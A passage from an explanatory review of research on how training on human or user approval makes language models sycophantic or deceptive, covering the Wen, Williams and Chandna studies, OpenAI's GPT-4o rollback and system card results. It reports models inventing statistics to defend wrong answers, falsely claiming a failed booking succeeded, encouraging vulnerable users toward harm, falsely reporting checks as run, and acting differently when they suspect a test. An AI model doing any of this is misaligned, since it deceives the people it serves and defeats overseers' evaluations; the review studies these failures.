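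Lang and colleagues tested a learner that knew the simulated rater's beliefs in four cases based on this example and a similar one. The learner found the best policy in three cases, though the researchers considered one of these successes luck. Ordinary RLHF found it in none. Lang and Forré later proposed modelling raters' beliefs more generally. This work uses toy problems with a handful of states. It proves that a rater's false beliefs can be enough to produce deceptive behaviour, but not that they do so in practice. The model also assumes that the rater has no other biases, which Lang and colleagues call optimistic.

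### Wrong answers that persuade real evaluators

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF teaches language models to fool real people. They used two tasks in which they could check every answer:

- **Questions about a passage.** The model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The correct answers came from people who had read the passages without a time limit.
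- **Programming.** The model wrote a short program to solve a problem, and an average of 34 automatic tests determined whether the program was correct.

For the questions, the researchers trained two models, each with a different reward model. The task-specific reward model learned from people's judgments of arguments about the same kind of question. The general one learned from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two chatbots' answers. The researchers had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they used an automatic reward instead. Evaluators in a pilot study had mostly checked programs by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests in the set. This reward agreed with evaluators' judgments almost as well as evaluators agreed with one another.

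Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each question and ten minutes for each program, and they earned more when they were right. The last column of the table covers only items that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
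|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, so the models became more convincing without becoming more accurate. For programs, approval and the error rate rose by almost the same amount, so if correctness did not change at all, practically all of the extra approval went to wrong programs. Under the same assumption, with the task-specific reward model, evaluators accepted more wrong answers and also rejected more correct ones. Their final error rate of 58.5%, on questions with two possible answers, is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

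Evaluators tried at least as hard after the model was trained, using the full three minutes on questions and slightly longer than before on programs, but most of them made more errors. Wen and colleagues read the outputs to find out why. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, they were consistent, and some supported the wrong answer with invented statistics. Wrong programs became harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators thought to write.

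In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead. These models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled evaluators much less often. The flaws in the original rewards therefore caused at least part of the effect.

### What the models could not see

The result depends heavily on training details that the 2024 paper does not report. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined the published code and found that the reward models for the question-answering task received only the question, the two answers and the model's argument, not the passage. Such a reward model cannot tell whether an answer is correct, but it can reward an argument that sounds good.

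The policy saw only the first 482 tokens of each passage, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to answer the questions, and it rated 86% to 88% of them insufficient. When they reran the original code, the trained models chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

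They then repeated the training for the general reward model, this time giving both the reward model and the policy the whole passage. They also used a newer language model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original set-up it had stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing.

In a further test, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and the new prompts but removed the text they had restored. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the result did not meet their definition of the problem. The missing text was therefore not the only cause of the original decline, although they claim elsewhere that it was. The older model or the original prompts must also have contributed. Wen and colleagues used a looser definition, which counted any rise in approval out of proportion to the rise in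 correctness. A policy that stays at chance while its arguments become more persuasive would still meet that definition.

Wen and colleagues responded that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, because real evaluators also work with limited information. This partly justifies the reward models, since nobody can read several thousand words in three minutes, and a reward model without the passage resembles a rater who never opens the source. But it does not justify withholding the passage from the policy. A policy that cannot see the evidence has no honest way to improve, so it can only learn to persuade, whereas in ordinary training a better answer is often the easiest way to win approval.

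The critics did not rerun the study with human evaluators, the training with the task-specific reward model, or the programming experiment. They found that the training code cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read. The original models did fool people, so tricks learned from an automatic reward can carry over to human judges, but the experiment is weak evidence about how often this happens under normal conditions. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they consider it better established for feedback from users than from paid annotators.

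### Training on users' approval

Micah Carroll, one of the critics, had led a study of user feedback, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Developers have reasons to use such ratings, which cost nothing and show whether customers are satisfied. Another language model played the users and supplied the ratings. The researchers repeated a cycle of conversations, ratings and training until user satisfaction stopped rising.

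The model had already gone through safety training and at first behaved well in almost all cases. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in each of four settings:

- **Therapy-like conversations.** Users said that they strongly wanted to do something harmful and rewarded support for it. The model learned to encourage them.
- **Bookings.** The model's attempt to make a booking failed, but users could not see the error. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to talk users out of the trip.
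- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more of them went ahead.
- **Politics.** The model learned to agree strongly with users' views, however extreme.

The researchers then made the therapy-like setting more realistic by dividing the users into two groups. Users whose written backgrounds suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot rewarded harmful support, while those whose backgrounds suggested independence did not. Even when only 2% of users belonged to the gullible group, the model learned to recognise them and behaved properly with nearly everyone else.

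Such a small share is enough because the model can treat the two groups differently. Suppose harmful encouragement earns +1 from a gullible user and −1 from anyone else, and a sensible reply always earns 0. A model that encouraged everyone would average 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, so training would discourage it. A model that encouraged only the gullible users would average +0.02, slightly more than the 0 it would earn by being sensible with everyone. The same is true in the amplification theorems, because the policy optimizes its response to each prompt separately. With fewer gullible users, the model has fewer examples to learn from, but it still has the incentive.

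Average measures of behaviour can miss a pattern like this. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and sometimes scored better.

Williams and colleagues decided in advance that some simulated users would reward harm, so their results cannot show how many real users would. They argue only that a small minority plausibly does, and they describe the advice setting as unrealistic because users who took the harmful step had a good experience and became more generous with their ratings. The conversations also lasted only one or two turns, so they left out later reactions. A real customer who arrived at the airport without a ticket would complain and perhaps stop using the service. The written hints about gullible users may also be clearer than what a chatbot could learn from an ordinary conversation, though a long chat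 history might reveal more.

The users were also language models, and in three of the settings Llama-3-8B-Instruct played both the assistant and the user who rated it. Some of the learned behaviour could therefore have exploited quirks of the simulated user that real people do not share. The lie about the booking is unlikely to have done so, because a person who could not see the error would have no reason to doubt the lie.

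### Which experiments isolate the rater's error

To show that raters' mistakes caused a gap between approval and quality after training, researchers have to change the mistakes while keeping everything else the same, because the gap alone is not enough evidence.

| Experiment | Judge during training | Measure of quality | Did the researchers vary the judge's error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand | People watching a video | Someone noticed the trick | No |
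| Software installation | Simulated rater who sees only the log | Values fixed in advance | Yes, by making the rater more or less suspicious |
| Questions and programming | Reward models without the passage, or two easy tests | Answer key or full set of tests | Partly, by training other models on true correctness |
| User feedback | Language models playing users | Record of events and a separate language model | Yes, by making users gullible or independent |

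The installation and user-feedback experiments give the clearest evidence of cause, because the policy's behaviour changed when the judge's weakness changed. But the researchers invented the weakness in both cases, and in the user-feedback experiments it may not always be an error. A user who thinks she has a ticket is wrong about a fact. It is less clear that a user who rewards encouragement to take a drug is making a mistake, as with flattery in personal advice, and the simulation does not specify whether such users would later regret it. Williams and colleagues also mention users who might deliberately reward harmful replies to corrupt the model, which would not be a mistake.

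The experiments by Wen and colleagues have the opposite strengths. Their human evaluators had real blind spots, which the study measured directly by recording when they approved wrong answers. But the models were trained on reward models or easy tests, not on any of these evaluators' judgments, and the control replaced the whole flawed reward with one based on ground truth. The study therefore cannot show how much of the damage came from human error in the ratings and how much from a reward model that could not see the passage. For the general reward model, the rerun by Chandna and colleagues suggests that the missing passage mattered a great deal.

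An experiment could isolate the effect of human error by dividing raters at random. One group would compare answers in three minutes, and the other would have the passage and unlimited time. The researchers would train a reward model on each group's choices and a policy against each reward model, give all four models the full passage, and score the results against the answer key. If only the policy trained on the hurried raters' choices became more persuasive without becoming more accurate, the cause would be what those raters missed.

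## Sycophancy in deployed assistants

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. Its training had partly used ordinary users' ratings, so the case resembles the 2018 objection more closely than a laboratory experiment can. OpenAI explained what happened in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the week of the rollback, and gave more technical detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

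### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and OpenAI updated its personality and helpfulness every few months. For each update, the company tests many small adjustments separately, combines them in a single model and evaluates the result. The last stage of training is reinforcement learning on several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like them. The weight given to each signal shapes the finished model's behaviour.

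The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory (the information ChatGPT keeps about a user), and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Before launch, the new model generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test prompts. OpenAI also ran an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the model, judging by their thumbs ratings, choices in side-by-side comparisons and usage patterns. Some expert testers, however, reported that the model "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but nobody had asked the testers to look for it, and no launch test measured it. OpenAI launched the model because the users' signals were positive, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

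The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Besides complimenting users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, which it credits to Bloomberg, in which someone posing as a person with an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations in praise of hunger and received them.

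### How several small changes can add up

OpenAI's first explanation was that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. One critic, in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, called this explanation "paper thin". In a second post, OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together the changes had weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable responses, which had probably amplified the shift. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. The company called this account an early assessment.

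The amplification formula shows how a team could approve every change and still be surprised by their combined effect. Suppose the existing reward favours correction by 0.5 and each of three changes moves it 0.2 towards agreement. As before, the base policy agrees with mistaken users 20% of the time and the optimization strength is 5.

| Changes included | Reward gap (positive favours agreement) | Rate of agreement after training |
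|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | 2% |
| Any one | −0.3 | 5% |
| Any two | −0.1 | 13% |
| All three | +0.1 | 29% |

The numbers in this example are invented, since OpenAI published neither its weights nor its rates. Testing each change alone would show the rate of agreement rising from 2% to 5%, and adding three such rises would suggest a final rate of about 12%. With all three changes together, the rate would be 29%, because the changes add up in the reward and the rate depends exponentially on the reward.

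If the thumbs ratings had been neutral between agreement and correction, they could only have weakened the preference for correction in this simple model. The rate of agreement would have risen towards the base policy's 20%, but not above it. A higher rate requires a signal that favours agreement. We can't tell whether the April model exceeded its base rate without measurements of GPT-4o before reinforcement learning.

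### Does the case support the rater-error explanation?

OpenAI's A/B test is the most useful evidence because it came close to showing optimized responses to the raters, which helps to separate the raters' biases from accidental errors in the reward model. Users approved of the update, which suggests that training had followed their taste rather than a quirk of the reward model. But the test measured approval of the whole update, which may also have included real improvements, and its users were not necessarily the people whose ratings had trained the model.

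Thumbs ratings also miss errors that users don't notice. OpenAI defended the signal on the ground that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, which is reasonable when users notice the error. But a user who asks whether to take antibiotics for a cold and receives a confident yes has no reason to press thumbs-down. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that ratings favour agreement more when, as here, the rater wrote the question.

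It is unclear why many people complained once the model reached everyone, when the trial users had seemed satisfied. If the same people liked the flattery at first and disliked it after a few days, their early ratings were errors by their own standard. Alternatively, most users may have gone on liking it while a minority objected loudly. OpenAI did not publish individual users' ratings over time, which would distinguish these explanations.

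The expert testers' unease is similarly ambiguous. They were experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec well, so they may have noticed something that ordinary users missed. They may also have applied the company's standard to people who wanted something else. OpenAI settled the question by appealing to the Model Spec, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. The ratings could not establish that the users' preference for flattery was a mistake, so the company decided that it was. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, this is a normative assumption.

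Other facts suggest that user ratings were not the only cause. OpenAI said the primary signal had held sycophancy "in check", which implies that the model already tended towards it, and the company had worried about sycophancy before April. It changed several things in one release and did not say what the primary signal consisted of. If that signal came partly from paid raters, human judgments were restraining sycophancy as well as encouraging it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the incident says that sycophantic models may "exploit quirks in the human evaluators to look preferable". The GPT-4o case is consistent with that account, but OpenAI's evidence can't show how much of the flattery came from users' ratings.

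### A product metric that favoured the flattering model

Users' approval was a reward signal during training and then a factor in deciding whether to release the model. Choosing between the old and new versions by their A/B results is a form of best-of-N with N = 2, applied to whole models instead of single responses. A small preference for flattery among users can therefore affect a product even if developers remove user ratings from training, as long as they still use those ratings to decide whether to launch.

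OpenAI's account describes a case in which such metrics favoured a model that the company later judged too sycophantic. It does not show that the metrics rewarded the flattery itself, because users may have liked the fresher information or the new use of memory and tolerated the flattery.

Most of the company's remedies address this second step:

- It would treat personality, deception, reliability and hallucination as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B results look good and the concern rests on expert judgment.
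- It would add tests for sycophancy to the launch process and improve its offline and A/B tests.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing and might let volunteers try some models earlier.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

In the first post, OpenAI also promised to revise how it collects feedback and to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This would help with mistakes that users discover later, but a user who never learns that the advice was bad would still be satisfied a month afterwards. Long-term satisfaction may also reflect dependence on the chatbot. OpenAI also planned to let users choose among several default personalities, which makes sense if people want different tones but would not fix factual errors that they cannot see.

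### Developers' figures since then

OpenAI's next major model, GPT-5, was less sycophantic than GPT-4o on the company's own test. *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a table on the benchmark site Wizwand, lists a sycophancy score of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the main version of GPT-5 and 4 for the version that reasons before it answers, reductions of 64% and 72%. OpenAI also measured live conversations. According to Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*, sycophantic replies became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users in preliminary tests. The A/B test in April 2025 had recorded whether people liked the model but not whether it flattered them.

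Anthropic reports a fall of similar size. Its Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower on sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1, according to *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), an assessment that traces the figure to the company's announcements. Anthropic measured sycophancy with Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model plays the user and another grades the conversation. We cannot tell from a relative fall how often the newer models still flatter people.

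Developers also publish system cards, which are reports on the tests they ran before releasing a model. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic described sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, but added a caveat about "wet blanket" responses. The caveat matters because a test that counts only unwarranted agreement would give a perfect score to a model that objected to everything. Useful tests must also include people who are right or whose plans are sound, and check that the model tells them so.

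Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, describes the model's performance on user wellbeing as broadly comparable to that of its predecessor, Opus 5. User wellbeing is related to sycophancy but concerns how a model treats vulnerable people. Google also tests its models for sycophancy. Its newest Gemini model misses the level that Google itself considers well balanced, according to *Когато изкуственият интелект се съгласява с нас дори когато грешим*, an article by the journalist Ariane Stürmer that the Bulgarian broadcaster BNT (БНТ Новини) carried in November 2026.

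OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes several results on related failures, all of them comparisons with the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol at the highest reasoning setting or across simulated conversations:

- **False reports about work.** In coding tasks chosen to tempt the models, Sol made misleading claims in its final message, such as saying that it had run a check when it had not, four times as often as Astra.
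- **Missing tools.** When a task called for a web search and the search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to mention this ten times as often.
- **Emotional reliance.** Astra broke OpenAI's policies less often in long simulated conversations with users at risk of depending on the chatbot.

The first two tests concern blind spots directly, because a user who sees only the final message usually can't tell whether the work was done. The software-installation example of Lang and colleagues involves the same kind of blind spot. These results are encouraging, though a model that reports its work honestly can still praise a bad business plan.

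Another test in the card shows how relying on user feedback limits what developers can measure. OpenAI collected conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, gave the same prompts to Astra and counted the errors. Astra made substantially fewer than Sol. But because the test used only conversations with errors that users had noticed, it could cover errors that users believed, such as those they found flattering, only by chance.

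### What outside testers find

Results from outside tests are less uniform. Wizwand's *Sycophancy detection on SYCON-Bench raw n=100* lists April 2026 results for models from several companies. GPT-5.2 had a sycophancy rate of 53% and GPT-4o 34%, the reverse of the improvement that OpenAI reported for GPT-5. With 100 items per model, chance alone would rarely produce a 19-point difference. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because GPT-5.2 is a later model than GPT-5 and the tests may count different behaviour as sycophantic. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest rate, 68%. Rates can also vary widely between models from the same company, as with Llama 4 Maverick at 58% and Llama 4 Scout at 16%.

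Researchers at the Technical University of Würzburg-Schweinfurt wrote 192 prompts in which a person describes manipulative, selfish or reckless conduct, justifies it and asks whether it is all right. In one, the speaker criticises a brother and sister to their parents and asks whether it isn't natural that the parents then trust the speaker more. Alibaba's Qwen called this kind of behaviour "healthy and mature", while Claude pointed out warning signs. БНТ Новини reports that the chatbots challenged the user in nine cases out of ten. They agreed more readily in morally grey cases, such as telling a partner white lies to avoid an argument.

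Cheng and colleagues had found much more affirmation when they compared chatbots with people, but they used different prompts and a different measure. An outside judge also has the least ground for calling agreement an error in grey cases. The Würzburg test used single questions and answers, and the models were at least a year old when the article appeared, so the test does not describe the newest systems.

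Chatbots can also give in to users over several turns on questions with clear answers. A report by UNESCO and University College London found that many models recall facts about climate change well but soon abandon them when a user objects. TechRadar's *I tried lying to ChatGPT and Gemini, claiming to be an expert* describes a similar test of the free versions of three chatbots. The reporter made false claims, pretended to be an expert, cited an invented study and finally threatened to delete the account. ChatGPT conceded early on that the objections were fair, but kept its facts in line with the scientific consensus. After the threat, it apologised for being "too defensive" and reassured the reporter that the claims had merit.

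One conversation per chatbot is weak evidence of how often this behaviour occurs, but it does show why scores differ so much between tests. ChatGPT would count as firm on a test that checked only the final facts, but as sycophantic on a test for unearned reassurance.

### When a model suspects a test

Newer models often suspect that they are being tested, which has made results from prepared tests harder to trust. Anthropic announced its latest models on 9 November 2026 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Both voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

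The same problem affects GPT-6 Astra. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, found signs that Astra was aware of being tested in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 28% for the earlier GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, the figure for Astra was 51%. According to OpenAI, Apollo therefore concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. Apollo tested for deception and sabotage, but the same reasoning applies to flattery, because a model that recognises a test of its honesty may correct a user it would otherwise reassure.

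Measurements of live conversations largely avoid this difficulty because the users and their questions are real. But only the company that runs the service can take these measurements, and it chooses which ones to publish.

### Scale, commercial pressure and missing comparisons

Real use exposes failures that developers did not think to test for. OpenAI acknowledged that it was seeing more people ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. Small changes in behaviour can also affect many people. OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If one in a hundred of them asks a question each week that rests on a false belief, an update that raises the rate of agreement from 20% to 30% produces half a million more false confirmations every week.

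The GPT-4o case is also good evidence of commercial pressure. When a warning from its own experts conflicted with positive results from users, OpenAI followed the users. A company that depends on people coming back has a reason to make the same choice again, whether or not the users are mistaken. This pressure could produce flattering assistants even if the reward model accounted perfectly for human error, because the company might prefer to sell what people like.

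Reports from users are much weaker evidence of how often harm occurs. The critic who found OpenAI's first explanation thin also discussed press accounts of people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced, and argued that the update made an existing pattern worse. Such accounts can't give a rate of harm, because they don't count the users who were unaffected. They also come mostly from relatives or from users who have since changed their minds, because someone who still believes the chatbot sees no harm to report.

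Outsiders cannot track sycophancy across successive system cards. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, and that readers should generally not compare scores from earlier cards with the newest ones. Each new model also differs from the last in its data, size and training, so even a consistent measure would show whether sycophancy had fallen but not why.

OpenAI could investigate the April update more directly by training a version of the model with each combination of the three changes it named, eight in all, and testing each for sycophancy. If the versions with the thumbs signal agreed with mistaken users more than otherwise identical versions without it, the ratings would be a cause. To find out whether those ratings were also mistakes, OpenAI would have to ask the same users to rate the answers again once they knew what was wrong with them.

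## Comparing models before and after human feedback

If raters' errors cause sycophancy, a model should be more sycophantic after training on their ratings than before. Researchers can check this by asking successive versions of one model the same questions. Most developers build a chatbot in stages, starting with pretraining, which produces the base model. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses, such as those OpenAI's contractors wrote for InstructGPT. In the preference stage, it learns from comparisons between responses, through either RLHF or a related method such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred responses more likely without using a separate reward model.

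If a model's sycophancy score stays flat through the preference stage, the ratings did not cause the sycophancy, but they failed to remove it. In the example with a true preference of 0.5 for correction, accurate ratings cut agreement with mistaken users from 20% to 2%.

### Model size and RLHF steps

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) is an early comparison of this kind. Each prompt gives a user's short biography and their opinion on a question, then asks the model the same question. In one, Alice, a natural language processing researcher, rejects the claim that most recent research on open-ended text generation is on the wrong track, then asks whether the assistant agrees with the claim. Other questions covered politics and philosophy. None of the questions has an agreed answer, so the test measures how often the model sides with the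 user, and 50% is neutral.

Perez and colleagues varied the size of the model and the number of RLHF steps, starting from zero. Sycophancy rose steeply with size and hardly changed with the number of steps. Large base models, which had no RLHF training, already picked the answer that matched the user's view. They called this "worrying yet perhaps expected", because the internet text that base models learn from contains conversations between people with similar views.

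Many readers nevertheless took the graph to show that RLHF increases sycophancy, and the paper is still cited for that claim. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) cites it as a demonstration that RLHF can amplify the tendency. Critics of this reading answered that the graph shows sycophancy growing with model size and no clear effect of RLHF. Among models with 22 billion parameters, sycophancy if anything fell as the number of RLHF steps increased. At the largest size, the base model and the reward model were the least sycophantic, and the RLHF models were in no particular order. By that description, RLHF could still have a small early effect, since the RLHF models were more sycophantic than the base model they came from.

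The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *openai api base models are not sycophantic at any size* (2023), doubted the result for a different reason. A base model predicts text, and nothing in Alice's prompt indicates that the assistant is a yes-man, so nostalgebraist saw no reason for the model to be so confident that it is one. nostalgebraist then tested OpenAI's models on the NLP questions. A quick first run gave 48% to 57% agreement for the base models and over 90% for two later models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. A more careful run gave 53.7% for the base model davinci and 53.5% for the newer davinci-002, and agreement did not grow with size. A reader with access to the base version of GPT-4 reported 56.7% on 1,000 questions.

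The discussion under the post ruled out several simple explanations. Anthropic's researchers had counted the questions on which the agreeing answer was more likely, while nostalgebraist had averaged its probability, but recomputing the results the other way made little difference. Copying the exact ending of Anthropic's prompts also made little difference, moving davinci to 56.7% and davinci-002 to 52.6%. Another reader suspected that Anthropic's "zero-step" models had already had some training as assistants, which Perez denied. The difference between the two companies' base models therefore seems real, but nobody has established its cause. One commenter guessed that it depends on the training text and the prompt, because people on some websites mostly agree and on others mostly argue.

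The OpenAI comparison supports the rater-error account better than the other one does, because the sycophantic models had been trained using human judgments. But text-davinci-001 was much less sycophantic than text-davinci-002 (about 60% in the early run), even though OpenAI trained both by the same general method, so the method alone did not determine how sycophantic the models became.

*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) used the same kind of opinion questions to test Google's PaLM models with up to 540 billion parameters. It found that sycophancy grew significantly with model size and again with instruction tuning. Instruction tuning is a form of SFT that trains on examples, not comparisons between responses, so a rater's misjudged comparison cannot explain the second increase.

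### Sycophancy during Claude 2's training

Sharma and colleagues had access to something outsiders rarely see, the successive versions of a commercial model during its reinforcement learning. They tracked three measures as Anthropic trained Claude 2:

- feedback sycophancy, or how much more favourably the model comments on an argument when the user says she likes it than when she says she dislikes it
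- answer sycophancy, or how far the model's accuracy moves when the user hints at an answer
- mimicry, or how often the model repeats a user's mistake about who wrote a poem

Feedback sycophancy and mimicry rose during reinforcement learning, but answer sycophancy did not show the same increase. The model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues inferred that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed too. They added that reinforcement learning would have removed the sycophancy if the reward model had strongly penalized it.

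This is the most direct evidence about human ratings in a real training run, though Claude 2's reward model was also trained on AI judgments of harmlessness. The increases were partial, as expected from the crowdworkers' modest preference for agreement. But their direction is hard to attribute to the raters, because mimicry fell when the researchers used the same reward model for best-of-N sampling on an earlier Claude. Something else must have differed between the two procedures, perhaps the prompts or the starting model.

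### Following open models stage by stage

Since 2025 several groups have studied models whose developers publish a version from every training stage. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three published sycophancy tests on each of OLMo 3 (7 billion parameters), Tülu 3 (8 billion) and SmolLM3 (3 billion). The preference stage raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five. The models' scores after SFT were already at least 92% of their scores after the preference stage.

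Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) got a different result for the same model with a different test. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, they asked OLMo 3 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged its answers in 11 wordings of varying force, such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The last row of the table gives their results, and the other rows come from Yang and colleagues.

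| What the test counts, OLMo 3 7B | Base model | After SFT | After DPO | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer in maths or medicine after rebuttals | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Siding with the user's opinion | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Affirming the user, or not challenging her, in personal matters | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Giving up a correct multiple-choice answer when challenged | not given | 12% | 32% | about 32% |

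By the amplification formula, DPO multiplied the odds of giving in by about 3.5 on the last test and by only 1.15 on the first. In both tests, a user disputes a correct answer, but the tests differ in their questions, the wording of the challenge and whether the model writes freely. Those differences were enough to make the preference stage look either decisive or almost irrelevant.

The 92% figure also makes the preference stage look a little better than it is. On the opinion test, a model answering at random would score 50%, more than half of the released OLMo 3's score. Near the top of the scale, small gains in points can be large gains in odds. DPO raised Tülu 3's score from 84.8% to 92.0%, which roughly doubled its odds of siding with the user.

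OLMo 3's largest jump on the opinion test is hard to explain by ratings. The model gained 11.7 points in its last stage of training, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which scores a response by whether it passes an automatic check. Nobody has explained why this would make a model more likely to agree with a user's philosophical views.

A deeper problem with treating these experiments as tests of rater error is that the preference data contain hardly any human judgment. For half of OLMo 3's main preference pairs, the developers took the preferred response from a large Qwen model and the rejected one from a tiny one, with no judge. GPT-4.1 judged the other half, and an AI judge also produced Tülu 3's pairs. The comparisons show that a preference stage can leave sycophancy alone or raise it without human raters, but they give little evidence of what human raters would have done.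 Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of training data may bear more responsibility than users' preferences. That seems right for these models, but it does not carry over to Claude 2 or GPT-4o, where people's ratings were part of the training signal.

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) is the widest survey, covering 741 model versions from 30 lines of development, 504 of them from the middle of pretraining. In each trial, Huang and Cai showed the model a short account of a moral situation, for example from someone who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. They wrote the assistant's verdict themselves ("wrong" or "acceptable"), so that every version started from the same answer, and then had the user disagree. As a control, they had the user make a neutral remark instead, because models sometimes drop a verdict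 for no reason.

In most lines the model already gave in before SFT or any preference stage. From the base model to the released one, the extra chance of abandoning the verdict changed by a median of 11 percentage points, in either direction. The time at which the habit appeared varied a great deal:

- OLMo 3's extra chance of giving in jumped from 24 to 59 points within 2,000 steps, late in pretraining, when its developers began to mix in data containing instructions.
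- Apertus stayed low throughout pretraining and rose from 10 to 27 points at SFT.
- K2-Horizon gave in from the earliest version that Huang and Cai could measure.

Later training did determine which questions a model gives in on. For each released model, Huang and Cai tried to predict the items on which it would yield most. Its own version from just after the preference stage predicted them very well. The base model predicted them poorly, as did a sister model that other developers had trained from the same base. Two assistants with the same average score can thus give in on quite different questions. If raters' blind spots were shaping behaviour, they should show up more in the pattern across questions than in the average, but nobody has yet compared that pattern with what raters get wrong.

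### Several behaviours under one name

Some of the disagreement disappears when we don't treat sycophancy as a single quantity. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) separates two situations in 13 versions of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one, the prompt contains a multiple-choice question and the user's claim ("I think the answer is B"). In the other, the user objects after the model answers.

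They also measured separately how far a claim moves a model and how firmly the model held its answer, both in log-odds. Suppose a base model favours the right option over the wrong one by 1, and the user's claim moves it 1.5 towards the wrong one, so its answer changes. After further training, the lead might be 4 and the shift 3. A test that counts changed answers would then record an improvement, because the answer stays the same, even though the claim moves the model twice as far.

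Every base model deferred to claims in the prompt. The base models also ranked sources much as the released versions did, with a specialist professor above a stranger "who gets these things wrong almost every time". In ten such comparisons across all models and datasets, base and released versions agreed on the order in 196 of 200 cases. Much of the effect isn't deference, because the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which makes no claim about the right answer, had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement.

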